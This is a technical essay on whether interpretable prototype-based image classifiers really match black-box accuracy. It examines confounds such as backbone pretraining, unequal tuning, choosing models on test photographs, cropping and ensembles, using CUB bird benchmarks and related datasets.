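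Input resolution and the size of the feature grid also matter. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a 7 by 7 grid has one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, and a 14 by 14 grid has one for every 16. A developer who changes the backbone to give a prototype head the finer grid should give the baseline the same grid. Cropping to the bird has a similar effect to raising the resolution, because the bird then covers more of the pixels.

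Developers also have to train or freeze the same weights in both models. If they freeze one backbone and fine-tune the other, the difference in accuracy reflects both the head and the fine-tuning. Some methods freeze part of the backbone and train the rest. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. They freeze its original weights but insert new blocks and train those. Each new block starts as a copy of the one before it, with two layers set to zero so that it initially passes the features through unchanged. A matched baseline would put an ordinary head on the same enlarged backbone and train the same blocks.

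Anyone with both sets of starting weights can check the match by passing a few photographs through the two backbones before training. The features should be identical apart from rounding, and should stay that way after training if both backbones are frozen.

### Bird pretraining

ProtoTree (2021) used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species. Such a backbone has already learned to distinguish similar-looking animals, which is most of what classifying CUB images requires.

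Later prototype papers reused those weights. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, introduced ProtoPNeXt, a framework for training prototype networks, and ran it on six backbones. Five came from ImageNet, and the sixth was ProtoTree's ResNet-50. On uncropped CUB photographs, the best model on the iNaturalist backbone reached 87.0%, while the best models on the other five reached between 75.1% and 80.9%. (The VGG and DenseNet headings in that table appear to be swapped, which doesn't affect the range.)

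An earlier paper, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021), shows more clearly how this can distort a parity claim. Its model splits each prototype into several parts that can move relative to one another, so that the prototype can match a bird in a different pose. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen compared this model with plain networks and with ProtoPNets that they retrained on full photographs. The table gives their CUB results for the ResNet family, using the version with four movable parts per prototype.

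| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2% | 74.3% | 79.6% |

The number in each backbone's name is its layer count. The plain ResNet-50 lands between the other two in accuracy, as its depth would suggest, but with either prototype head it beats the much deeper ResNet-152 by 6.8 points.

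Donnelly and colleagues say in their main text that the ResNet-50 backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist and all the others on ImageNet. They don't say separately which weights the 78.7% baseline started from. The accuracies suggest ImageNet, since bird pretraining should have raised this baseline well above those on other backbones, as it did for the hybrids.

If that is right, the apparent gain of 7.7 points comes from both the new head and better pretraining. The deformable head gains only 0.8 points on ResNet-34 and 0.4 on ResNet-152. If it gained about as much on ResNet-50, the bird pretraining would account for roughly 7 of the 7.7 points. The original ProtoPNet head gives a similar estimate. It loses 3.6 points on ResNet-34 and 4.9 on ResNet-152 but gains 2.4 on ResNet-50, so the pretraining may have more than offset a loss of about four points from the head.

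This inference is based on three backbones and could be wrong. The baseline might have started from iNaturalist weights and then been trained badly. Training a plain ResNet-50 from ProtoTree's weights with the same recipe would settle the question, and its accuracy would be the right number to compare with 86.4%. Willard and colleagues have since listed the 78.7% figure as the baseline for their 87.0% model, an apparent gain of 8.3 points.

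Donnelly and colleagues also rank their models against published black-box classifiers. They mark which methods cropped the photographs but not how each backbone was pretrained, so the ranking doesn't show how much pretraining on iNaturalist contributed.

### Two kinds of pretraining on one architecture

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* offers a cleaner comparison on images of the digestive tract. It uses two versions of the same small vision transformer, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images. Both were pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The backbone stays frozen in every experiment.

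The transformer divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The interpretable head clusters the training patches of each class and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. For a patch with features f, its similarity to prototype p is

similarity(f, p) = 1 − ‖f − p‖ / Σⱼ ‖f − pⱼ‖

where the sum runs over all the prototypes. After rescaling, the head translates each similarity into a word such as "low" or "high". It then applies rules of the form "if the patch is highly similar to this abnormal prototype and weakly similar to this normal one, then it is abnormal". To classify a whole image, it takes a vote over the patches.

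The other classifiers are a linear probe, a kernel support vector machine (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They use the same frozen features and the same voting. The table shows how well each method marked polyps in the Kvasir-SEG dataset, using features from the transformer's second-to-last block. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true polyp regions, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect.

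| Classifier | Dice score, GastroNet pretraining | Dice score, ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.80 | 0.57 |

When both use the same features, the rules score 0.02 lower than a linear probe on GastroNet features and 0.07 lower on ImageNet features. Comparing the rules on GastroNet features with a linear probe on ImageNet features would make interpretability appear to raise the score by 0.11.

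The accuracy lost by using the interpretable head therefore depends on the backbone, even in a fair comparison. The rules probably lose less on the GastroNet features because those already separate polyps well from healthy tissue. The same pattern appears in separating normal from abnormal capsule-endoscopy images, measured by AUC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores above a random normal one. The rules reach an AUC of 0.80 against the linear probe's 0.83 with GastroNet, and 0.78 against 0.84 with ImageNet. The paper concludes that interpretability caused no significant loss of accuracy, which seems fair for the GastroNet features but too generous for the ImageNet ones.

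The paper doesn't compare the rules with networks trained end to end, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing the rules over a fine-tuned black box.

The shared voting may also lower the black-box classifiers' accuracy. In the classification tasks, every patch of an abnormal image is labeled "abnormal" during training, including patches of healthy tissue. A linear probe on the average of all 196 patches would not need those doubtful labels and might do better. The reported gap measures the accuracy lost by using the rules within a patch-voting system. The loss could be larger relative to the best black-box head on the same backbone.

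### Test photographs in the pretraining data

Some of the test photographs may have been in a backbone's pretraining data. The CUB website carries a warning that some of the dataset's images also appear in ImageNet.

Suppose that a share q of the test photographs appeared in the pretraining data, and that both models classify all of those correctly. Then

measured head cost = (1 − q) × head cost on unseen photographs

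If 5% of the test images were also in the pretraining data and the interpretable head truly lowers accuracy by 4 points, the measured loss in a matched comparison would be 3.8 points, so a small overlap does little harm. Overlap matters somewhat more if only one backbone saw the photographs. If the other model would have misclassified 20% of them, a 5% overlap adds one point to the gap. At that error rate, overlap alone could explain a 7-point gap only if it covered more than a third of the test set. The advantage of bird pretraining therefore probably comes mostly from learning about similar birds rather than from memorising test images.

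Stanford Dogs, another common benchmark for prototype models, is a worse case because its photographs come from ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has probably trained on many of the test images with their breed labels. Parity on Stanford Dogs is therefore weak evidence of parity on photographs the backbone has never seen.

Researchers can look for duplicates by finding the pretraining image closest to each test image in feature space and inspecting the closest pairs. They can then report both models' accuracy without the duplicates. The search requires access to the pretraining images, which outsiders don't have for CLIP, a backbone OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images.

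### New generations of backbones

Prototype papers have moved from ResNets to newer backbones, which makes their accuracies hard to compare across years. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, is only slightly larger than ResNet-50, with 27.8 million parameters against 23.5 million. Carretero and colleagues trained both with ordinary heads and the same recipe. On CUB, ResNet-50 reached 72.6% and ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 84.2%; on cars, they reached 71.9% and 87.8%.

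The prototype model OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on CUB with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, 13.0 points above the plain ResNet-50. The change of backbone accounts for 11.6 of those points and the interpretable head for 1.4.

Even careful papers compare their results with earlier work that used a different backbone. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoTree's CUB accuracy as 82.2%, 2.0 points below the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny. Willard and colleagues list the same figure under ResNet-50, the backbone with bird pretraining. The 2.0-point gap therefore seems to reflect a difference in backbones as well as heads, so it can't be read as the accuracy lost to ProtoTree's head. Carretero and colleagues chose ConvNeXt-Tiny partly because PIP-Net and two other recent prototype models have published results on it, so the comparisons with those models are more closely matched.

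DINO and CLIP change the pretraining objective as well as the data. Zhu and colleagues chose DINO transformers because their features already encode a lot about the parts of objects, which helps a head that has to find parts. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which can name the species in the photograph. A hybrid on either backbone could beat a ResNet from 2018 even if its interpretable head lowered accuracy, so a paper that claims parity also needs to report the accuracy of an ordinary head on the same backbone.

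### OPAL's matched comparison

Carretero and colleagues do this on a larger scale. They train each of nine convolutional backbones on each of five datasets twice, once with an ordinary linear head and once with OPAL. Both versions start from the same ImageNet weights and use images of the same size. The researchers fine-tune the whole network in both versions for 30 epochs, with the same optimiser and learning rate. They choose the final version of each model using held-out validation images and average the test accuracy over three runs.

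OPAL matched or beat its own backbone in 39 of the 45 settings, with a mean gain of 2.94 points. Its largest loss was 1.0 point. Since both models share a backbone, better pretraining can't explain the result.

The gains are very uneven, though. They average 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only 1.1 on both pets and dogs and 0.4 on flowers. They tend to be large where the baseline is surprisingly weak. The plain ResNet-50 baseline reached 72.6% on CUB photographs cropped to the bird, while the plain ResNet-50 in Donnelly and colleagues' table reached 78.7% on full photographs, which should be harder. The one Janusz and colleagues report reached 84.5%, above the 80.8% that OPAL achieves with ResNet-50. Those networks were trained differently, so comparing them with OPAL can't isolate how much accuracy its head loses, but their results suggest that a plain ResNet-50 can do much better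 than this baseline.

The ConvNeXt results on cars suggest the same thing. The plain network's accuracy falls from 87.8% to 83.9% to 82.1% as the backbone grows from Tiny to Small to Base, although a larger backbone would be expected to do at least as well. OPAL rises slightly over the same range, from 90.3% to 91.4%. Its gain over the plain network therefore grows from 2.5 to 9.3 points, and 5.7 of those 6.8 added points come from the baseline getting worse. The shared recipe may suit OPAL better, which would be a matter of tuning rather than of the backbone.

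### Why a head might raise accuracy

An interpretable head can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to readability. OPAL's head gives each class five channels, which serve as its prototypes. At each position in the image, the channels compete through a softmax. The head then takes each channel's highest value over the image and scales the resulting list z to length 1. Every class c has a fixed target vector of length 1, called an anchor and written a_c, that is perpendicular to all the others. The class score is

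score(c) = −‖z − a_c‖

so the prediction is the class whose anchor is nearest. An ordinary head learns its final weights freely, whereas OPAL's anchors never move. The backbone has to arrange its features around them.

Carretero and colleagues tested the components separately on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Full OPAL beat the plain network by 1.56 points on average across the five datasets. A reduced version still gained 1.28 points. It kept the anchors but dropped the competition and averaged each channel over the whole image, so that no single region accounted for a channel's value. On CUB, the reduced version was 0.6 points less accurate than full OPAL, but its prototypes landed on the same body part much less consistently (a score of 40.3 against 50.5).

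Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from the fixed anchors, which a developer could also use in a black-box model. Full OPAL scores about 0.3 points higher than the reduced version on average, but slightly lower on cars and flowers. This is good evidence that tying each score to an image region does not reduce accuracy much on these datasets, but much weaker evidence that interpretability improves accuracy.

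The anchors may help by acting as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting its training images too closely. Because z has no negative entries, its distance from an anchor always lies between 0 and √2. With 200 bird species, even a perfect match gives the correct species a probability of only

1 / (1 + 199 × e^(−√2)) ≈ 0.02

The classification loss cannot get close to zero, so training keeps pulling even correctly classified photographs towards their anchor. An ordinary head can shrink its loss on such photographs by making its weights larger. The tests of separate components don't isolate this effect, so it is only a possible explanation.

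OPAL's head is also larger than the linear head, with about 2.05 million parameters against 0.41 million on CUB with ResNet-50. The extra parameters alone don't seem to explain the gains on birds and cars, because adding only OPAL's wider layer to ConvNeXt-Tiny lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on birds and 1.5 on cars. On the other three datasets, the same layer raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points, so it could account for some of the gain. With one prototype per class, OPAL's head is about the same size as the linear head, and its average accuracy is 1.04 points below the baseline.

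The training loss can also give the hybrid an advantage. During training, Donnelly and colleagues add a margin that makes wrong species look closer than they are, which forces the network to separate the species further. In one of their tests on ResNet-50, the margin raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.4%. They adapted the margin from existing losses for ordinary face-recognition networks, so a plain bird classifier could train with one too.

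## Matching the tuning effort and the test protocol

OPAL and its plain counterparts shared a training recipe, yet some of the plain networks looked badly trained. Settings that suit one head can work poorly for another, so identical settings don't guarantee equal tuning. A fair comparison puts the same effort into tuning each model, then tests them all in the same way.

Suppose that the baseline could reach accuracy B with good tuning and the hybrid could reach H. If poor tuning leaves the baseline b points short and the hybrid h points short, then

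reported gap = (B − b) − (H − h) = (B − H) + h − b

If the opaque baseline is tuned less carefully than the hybrid, the accuracy gap looks smaller than it is, and a real loss can look like a gain. The opposite imbalance exaggerates the gap and can hide parity. Both errors occur, but I expect the first to be more common, because people who invent a hybrid have more reason to tune it than to tune the baseline.

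### ProtoPNet against two sets of baselines

Chen and colleagues trained the plain baseline networks on the same cropped and augmented photographs as the ProtoPNets, and averaged each accuracy over three runs.

Five years later, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, fine-tuned five of the same six backbones with an ordinary linear head. They started from ImageNet weights and trained the whole network for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 that fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Their only augmentation was random horizontal flipping. They then rewrote the head as a sum of prototypes without changing its class scores, so the accuracies they report are those of the plain networks.

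The table sets ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB against both sets of plain networks. A positive gap means that ProtoPNet is less accurate.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network, Chen and colleagues | Plain network, Tan and colleagues | Gap, older baseline | Gap, newer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | – | −1.5 | – |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | 81.2% | −2.9 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
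| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 2.1 | 5.8 |

On the five backbones that both papers cover, the average gap grows from 1.2 to 4.8 points. The gap on ResNet-34 doesn't change, while on VGG-19 a gain of 2.9 points becomes a loss of 3.2. The older figures already looked questionable, because the plain ResNet-152 was less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-34. With the newer recipe it is 3.9 points more accurate, which is closer to what one would expect.

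The two papers may have used different kinds of photograph, which affects whether the last column can be read as the accuracy lost to ProtoPNet's head. Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the bird. Tan and colleagues say that they used full images for cars and dogs, but they don't say whether they cropped the birds. They compare their results with published figures for cropped birds, so they may well have cropped too. If they didn't, their networks had the harder task, and the same recipe on cropped photographs would probably have produced a larger gap. Either way, cropping can't explain why the newer baselines are better.

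Tan and colleagues don't report their image size or the version of their ImageNet weights, and either could change accuracy by a few points. The newer gaps are therefore only an estimate of how much accuracy the interpretable head loses. They are still good evidence that the 2019 baselines were well below what these architectures can achieve on CUB.

A prototype head does not always lower accuracy. TesNet, a prototype network from 2021, still beats the newer baselines on three of the five backbones (82.8% against 82.3% on ResNet-34, 81.4% against 81.2% on VGG-19, and 84.8% against 84.1% on DenseNet-121). It loses by 3.5 points on ResNet-152 and 1.3 on DenseNet-161, which puts it 0.7 points behind on average. Against the 2019 baselines, TesNet would have won on all five backbones, by an average of 2.9 points. Someone who reused those older numbers in a new paper could have concluded that interpretability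 improves accuracy.

### A large search for better prototype networks

Willard and colleagues built ProtoPNeXt because they could not tell whether newer prototype networks were better designed or just better tuned. Prototype networks have many hyperparameters, or settings that a developer fixes before training, including the learning rate, the number of prototypes per class, the weights on the cluster and separation loss terms, and the number of extra layers after the backbone. Most papers in this line of work chose these settings without a systematic search.

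ProtoPNeXt uses Bayesian optimisation. The search algorithm fits a cheap statistical model that predicts accuracy from the hyperparameters, uses it to pick promising settings to try next, and updates it after each training run. Willard and colleagues gave every search 12 days of computing, as four parallel runs over three calendar days. They searched over three variants on each of six backbones:

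- the original ProtoPNet, which compares vectors by Euclidean distance
- the same model with cosine similarity
- a model with cosine similarity and prototypes whose parts can move

That comes to 18 searches and 216 days of computing.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

If both vectors have length 1, then ‖z − p‖² = 2 − 2 cos(z, p), so the two measures rank patches identically. The change therefore amounts to discarding the lengths of the feature vectors before comparing them.

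The next table gives the results on full CUB photographs. I have corrected the order of the VGG and DenseNet columns. The first three columns of numbers come from Donnelly and colleagues, who retrained ProtoPNet on full photographs. I have left out ResNet-50 because its pretraining included birds.

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation photographs | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test photographs |
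|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

In the validation column, ProtoPNeXt is on average 2.9 points more accurate than the retrained ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet is on average 2.3 points less accurate than the plain networks, while ProtoPNeXt is 0.5 points more accurate than them. ProtoPNet's lower accuracy therefore came at least partly from poor choices that its developers could have avoided while keeping the prototypes.

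Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and systematic tuning are enough to match later methods. The table broadly supports this, since the last column is within 1.5 points of Deformable ProtoPNet on every backbone. They also claim the best accuracy so far on two of the six backbones, ResNet-50 (87.0%) and DenseNet-161 (80.9%). On DenseNet-161, they compare their result with the 80.8% that Deformable ProtoPNet reached with its parts held still. With moving parts, Deformable ProtoPNet reached 81.2%.

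### Separating the similarity function from the tuning

The improvement over ProtoPNet has at least two causes, cosine similarity and tuning, and the searches give some idea of their relative size. On all six backbones, the cosine models with the first settings tried beat the best Euclidean model from the whole search. Switching to cosine similarity therefore helped the original design more than tuning it for 12 days did. However, Willard and colleagues list one set of search ranges for all variants. If those ranges happen to suit cosine similarity, the search was less likely to find good settings for the Euclidean models.

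Further tuning of the cosine models helped less. Of the 288 GPU-hours budgeted, their accuracy levelled off within 50 on two backbones and within 100 on the others. Donnelly and colleagues had reached similar or higher accuracy on the five backbones in the table using cosine similarity and hand-chosen settings, even when they stopped the prototype parts from moving. Their model also used a finer feature grid and an extra margin in the training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. But it suggests that the search raises the best achievable accuracy only a little and mostly makes good settings easier to find, which would matter to someone starting on a new dataset.

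The same searches cast doubt on the idea that letting prototypes move improves accuracy. With equal computing budgets and models chosen on validation photographs, fixed prototypes averaged 77.6% accuracy over the six backbones and moving ones averaged 77.0%. Willard and colleagues point out that the moving version has more hyperparameters and took longer to reach its best accuracy. The equal budget may therefore have left it less well tuned.

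### Whether the black box had the same search

The plain networks apparently did not get the same tuning as the prototype networks. Willard and colleagues tuned each prototype variant for 12 days on each backbone, but their baseline row repeats accuracies that Donnelly and colleagues had published earlier, so the plain networks had only whatever tuning went into that paper. This is reasonable for comparing prototype networks with one another, which was Willard and colleagues' aim, but it makes the average gain of 0.5 points useless for measuring how the interpretable head affects accuracy.

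Their results on Stanford Dogs show how much this could matter. After a shorter search of six days, ProtoPNeXt reached 78.8% with a VGG-19 backbone, 1.5 points above the 77.3% they list for the plain network. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a plain VGG-19 on full photographs with one simple recipe and reached 82.4%, 3.6 points above the tuned hybrid.

Face-recognition networks without prototypes already use cosine similarity and a margin like the one in Donnelly and colleagues' training loss. If cosine similarity also improved a plain bird classifier, part of ProtoPNeXt's improvement would not be due to its interpretable head. A matched search should try both an ordinary final layer and a cosine one on the black box.

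Equal tuning effort has no obvious definition. A plain network has fewer hyperparameters and skips the projection stage, so a search can test more settings for it in the same time. If both models get the same number of trials, the search covers a smaller share of the hybrid's larger space. The best solution is probably to plot accuracy against computing time for both models, as Willard and colleagues do for their prototype variants. If both curves have flattened, the exact definition of equal effort hardly matters.

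### Choosing the model on test photographs

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. If they choose the version by its accuracy on the test photographs, they partly select for luck on those photographs, and the reported accuracy will be too high. The usual remedy is to set aside some training photographs as a validation set, use those to choose the version, and use the test set only at the end.

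Many prototype papers did not tune on a separate validation set. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which introduced a model called PixPNet, found that test accuracy influenced training in ProtoPNet's original code. It also examined released code for ProtoPNet's image-classification descendants, including TesNet and ProtoTree, and found that none of it used a validation set. PixPNet's developers tuned their model only on validation photographs and still reached 81.8% accuracy on full CUB photographs with their best backbone. They describe this as improved interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy", though they compare PixPNet with other prototype networks and not with a black box.

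ProtoPNeXt, by Willard and colleagues, reports results for models chosen on test photographs and for models chosen on validation photographs, which gives a direct estimate of the effect. DenseNet-121 reached 77.6% when chosen on test photographs and 75.5% when chosen on validation photographs. Across all six backbones, the difference ranges from 0.2 to 2.1 points and averages about 1. That is small compared with the effect of a bad baseline, but large enough to decide whether many claims of parity hold.

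Not all of that difference is inflation. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n photographs is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

CUB has 5,794 test photographs, which gives a standard error of about 0.55 points at 77% accuracy. Willard and colleagues validated on a tenth of the training photographs, roughly 600, where the standard error is about 1.7 points. With a validation set that small, developers will often fail to pick the best version of a model. The lower figure is a fair estimate for the model Willard and colleagues picked, but they might have picked a better one with a larger validation set. Setting photographs aside also left the hybrid with a tenth less training data, which a developer can fix by retraining on all the training photographs once the settings are chosen.

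If the hybrid and the baseline went through the same number of versions, choosing the best version of each on test data would inflate both accuracies, and some of the inflation would cancel in the difference between them. Much less of it cancels when a developer picks the hybrid from hundreds of runs and trains the baseline once.

### Cropping the photographs

Cropping CUB photographs to the annotators' bounding boxes removes most of the background and makes every model more accurate. At test time, however, a person or another program must first find the bird, so accuracy on cropped photographs is the accuracy of that step and the model combined.

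Cropping also complicates parity claims because it seems to help prototype heads more than plain networks. Chen and colleagues report results on cropped images, and Donnelly and colleagues report results on full photographs. Across six backbones, the plain networks lose an average of 3.4 points without cropping, while ProtoPNet loses 5.4. The average gap between them grows from 0.8 points to 2.8. It grows on every backbone, and on DenseNet-121 it goes from 0.3 points to 4.2.

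These two sets of figures come from separate groups of training runs, so some of the change may be due to differences in the training recipes. ProtoPNet's accuracy seems stable across recipes. Chen and colleagues also trained three ProtoPNets on full photographs and got 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, all within 0.4 points of what Donnelly and colleagues found for the same backbones. A plausible explanation for the change is that each prototype takes its best match from anywhere in the image, so extra background gives it more chances to match something irrelevant. I don't know of a test of this, but it would be easy to train both kinds of head on both kinds of photograph with a single recipe.

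### Augmentation and the length of training

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the photographs, such as rotated or mirrored ones. Chen and colleagues augmented offline, making the copies in advance and saving them as a larger training set. Willard and colleagues augmented online, altering each photograph at random each time they loaded it. They rotated it by up to 15 degrees, distorted and sheared it slightly, and mirrored it half the time.

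The number of epochs, or passes through the training set, is a poor measure for comparing training effort between the two augmentation methods. If a developer has saved 20 altered copies of every photograph, an epoch involves 20 times as many training steps as it would with online augmentation. Two models trained for 50 epochs could therefore differ 20-fold in training steps, so a paper should give the number of images each model processed.

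Giving a baseline the same augmentation as the interpretable model doesn't make it strong either. Chen and colleagues trained their plain networks on the same augmented photographs as their ProtoPNets. Five of these architectures also appear as plain networks in Tan and colleagues' paper, and four of them scored 3.6 to 6.1 points higher there, even though Tan and colleagues used only horizontal flips. The learning rate or the length of training may explain more of the difference, but neither paper varied these for the plain networks.

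### Ensembles against single models

Chen and colleagues' combined ProtoPNet is an ensemble that adds up the class scores of three networks. This is usually more accurate than any one of the networks because their mistakes partly cancel. The ensemble reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, compared with 80.2% for its best member, and 80.8% on full photographs, compared with 75.7%.

These gains of about 5 points are larger than most of the accuracy gaps in dispute, and black-box models can form ensembles too. On full photographs, one plain DenseNet-161 in Donnelly and colleagues' table reaches 80.0%, so the ensemble of three ProtoPNets is only slightly more accurate than one ordinary network. A fair comparison would be with an ensemble of three plain networks on the same three backbones.

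Chen and colleagues argue that the combined model stays interpretable because its score is still a sum of weighted similarities. The score does have that form, but the user now has to consider 6,000 prototypes, and "similar" can mean different things in the three feature spaces. Donnelly and colleagues mark the ensembles in their comparison table, so readers can at least exclude them. The table lists ProtoTree, for example, at 82.2% as a single model and 87.2% as an ensemble of five.

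### Repeat runs and reruns by other people

Training the same network twice gives slightly different accuracies, because the initial weights of the new layers and the order of the photographs are random. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.1 and 0.4 points. If two runs each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.4 points. TesNet's lead of 0.2 points on VGG-19 could therefore easily be chance, but its lead of 0.7 on DenseNet-121 probably isn't. We can't be sure, because Tan and colleagues give only one figure per network.

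Repeating runs with one training recipe measures only the random variation between them. The plain VGG-19 in the 2019 paper had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs, but its accuracy was 6.1 points below that of the network Tan and colleagues trained.

Reruns by other researchers better expose a dependence on tuning. Xu-Darme and colleagues needed trained models for their study of heat maps, so they ran ProtoPNet's released code with its default settings for 50 epochs. With a VGG-19 backbone and cropped bird images, they got 75.1% accuracy, against the published 78.0%. They weren't attempting a replication and don't present this as a failed one. But the plain VGG-19 in the original paper also scored 75.1%, so anyone relying on the rerun would have found parity where Chen and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points.

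In their tests, ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist reached only 72.5% on cropped birds. Donnelly and colleagues got 81.1% from ProtoPNet with the same backbone and pretraining dataset, even though they used full photographs, which should be harder. The default settings may not suit this backbone, which was not among the six in the original paper. A critic who took the lower figure as ProtoPNet's accuracy would greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by using its interpretable head.

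In the same rerun, ProtoTree reached 83.1% on full photographs, slightly above its published 82.2%, so default settings don't always give poor results. A single disappointing rerun is weak evidence against a hybrid until someone has tried to tune it, and beating a single weak baseline is also weak evidence that a hybrid works well.

### What a fair report has to state

A reader can't judge a parity claim without the following information, for the hybrid and the black box alike:

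- The exact pretrained weights, the size of the photographs, and whether the models saw full or cropped images during training and testing.
- The settings searched, the number of training runs and the total computing time, with the final settings for each model.
- The photographs used to choose the final version, and whether the developers looked at test accuracy before that choice.
- The augmentation, and the number of images each model processed during training.
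- The accuracy of single models, with the mean and spread over at least three runs. The hybrid's accuracy should be the one after prototype projection, if it uses projection. Any ensemble needs an ensemble of plain networks beside it.
- The origin of the baseline figure. If the developers copied it from an earlier paper, they should also give the best published accuracy for the same backbone under the same conditions.

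If a hybrid's developers can run only one more experiment, they should probably retrain the plain network. It takes less compute to train than the hybrid, and in the ProtoPNet comparison a better training recipe for it changed the accuracy gap by as much as 6 points.

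## Choosing datasets that can reveal an accuracy cost

Even with a well-tuned baseline and an identical test protocol, a comparison measures the accuracy lost to the interpretable head on one dataset only. A head that compares patches or scores attributes should lose little accuracy on a dataset where patches or attributes are enough to tell the classes apart. Most parity claims are based on CUB, which may be such a dataset.

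### What CUB contains

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotations include an outline of each bird, a bounding box, the locations of its body parts and a set of attribute labels (Schlinge et al.). Nearly every photograph shows a single bird. The official split puts 5,794 photographs in the test set, which leaves about 30 per species for training.

Birds all have the same parts, and two species often differ only in the colour or pattern of one part. Prototype heads are designed to detect this kind of local evidence. ProtoPNet's last layer receives only the best match for each prototype, so it has no direct information about the number of matches or their arrangement. That rarely matters for identifying birds, but it could matter for a disease that doctors grade by the number of lesions. This is a plausible explanation for prototype heads' good results on CUB, but it seems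 to be untested. A direct test would train prototype and standard heads on classes that differ in their parts, and then on classes that have the same parts in different arrangements.

Having one bird per photograph may help too, because all the prototypes of a species then match the same animal. The larger gaps on uncropped photographs fit this idea but don't test it directly.

The small training set could also favour a hybrid because a plain network can easily overfit 30 photographs per species, while a constrained head may overfit less. If so, the hybrid's advantage should shrink on a much larger dataset, and some evidence from ImageNet supports this.

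Part labels don't raise accuracy unless a developer trains on them, but they influence which dataset developers use. Prototype consistency and stability scores require these labels, and CUB, a bird dataset, is the only one of the five main datasets in Carretero and colleagues' paper that has them. Developers therefore have a reason to design their models on CUB, and years of doing so could produce heads that suit it unusually well.

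### Attribute labels decided by majority vote

Concept bottleneck models need CUB's attribute labels, which are noisy for individual photographs. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species have the label "black wing", every photograph of that species gets it. They also dropped attributes that few species had, which left 112.

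After the vote, all CUB photographs of a species share the same list of 112 yes-or-no answers. Eight such answers can distinguish 256 classes, so 112 are more than enough for 200 species. If no two species share a list, a lookup table can always identify the species from a correct list, and the bottleneck removes no information that the classifier needs. A list of clinical signs will usually be less complete, so parity on CUB is weak evidence that a concept model would match a black box on a diagnosis.

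The vote also changes what the network learns to predict. If most photographs of a species show black-winged males, brown-winged females and birds whose wings are out of sight also get the label "black wing". The network can get these labels right only by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes. If the test labels come from the same vote, a low attribute error doesn't show that the model describes the bird in the photograph. Developers can separately test whether the attribute names matter at all by using random concept words.

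Koh and colleagues had a good reason to remove the label noise, but a parity test would be better if several people labeled each test photograph and the labels could differ between birds of the same species.

### Birds and cars against other fine-grained datasets

Carretero and colleagues compare eight earlier prototype models with a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny on five datasets. The table shows the accuracy difference in percentage points for five of the models, and the median for all eight. A negative number means the prototype model is less accurate. ProtoPool allows classes to share prototypes, and LucidPPN, by Pach and colleagues, separates colour from other features.

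| Model | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | −5.0 | −1.7 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −3.5 |
| TesNet | +0.4 | +4.8 | −2.3 | −4.6 | −12.2 |
| ProtoPool | +1.3 | +1.1 | −10.2 | −13.6 | −2.9 |
| PIP-Net | +0.1 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −4.5 | −3.8 |
| LucidPPN | −2.7 | +3.8 | +1.1 | −5.8 | −0.6 |
| Median of eight models | −1.4 | −0.4 | −6.1 | −8.4 | −3.7 |

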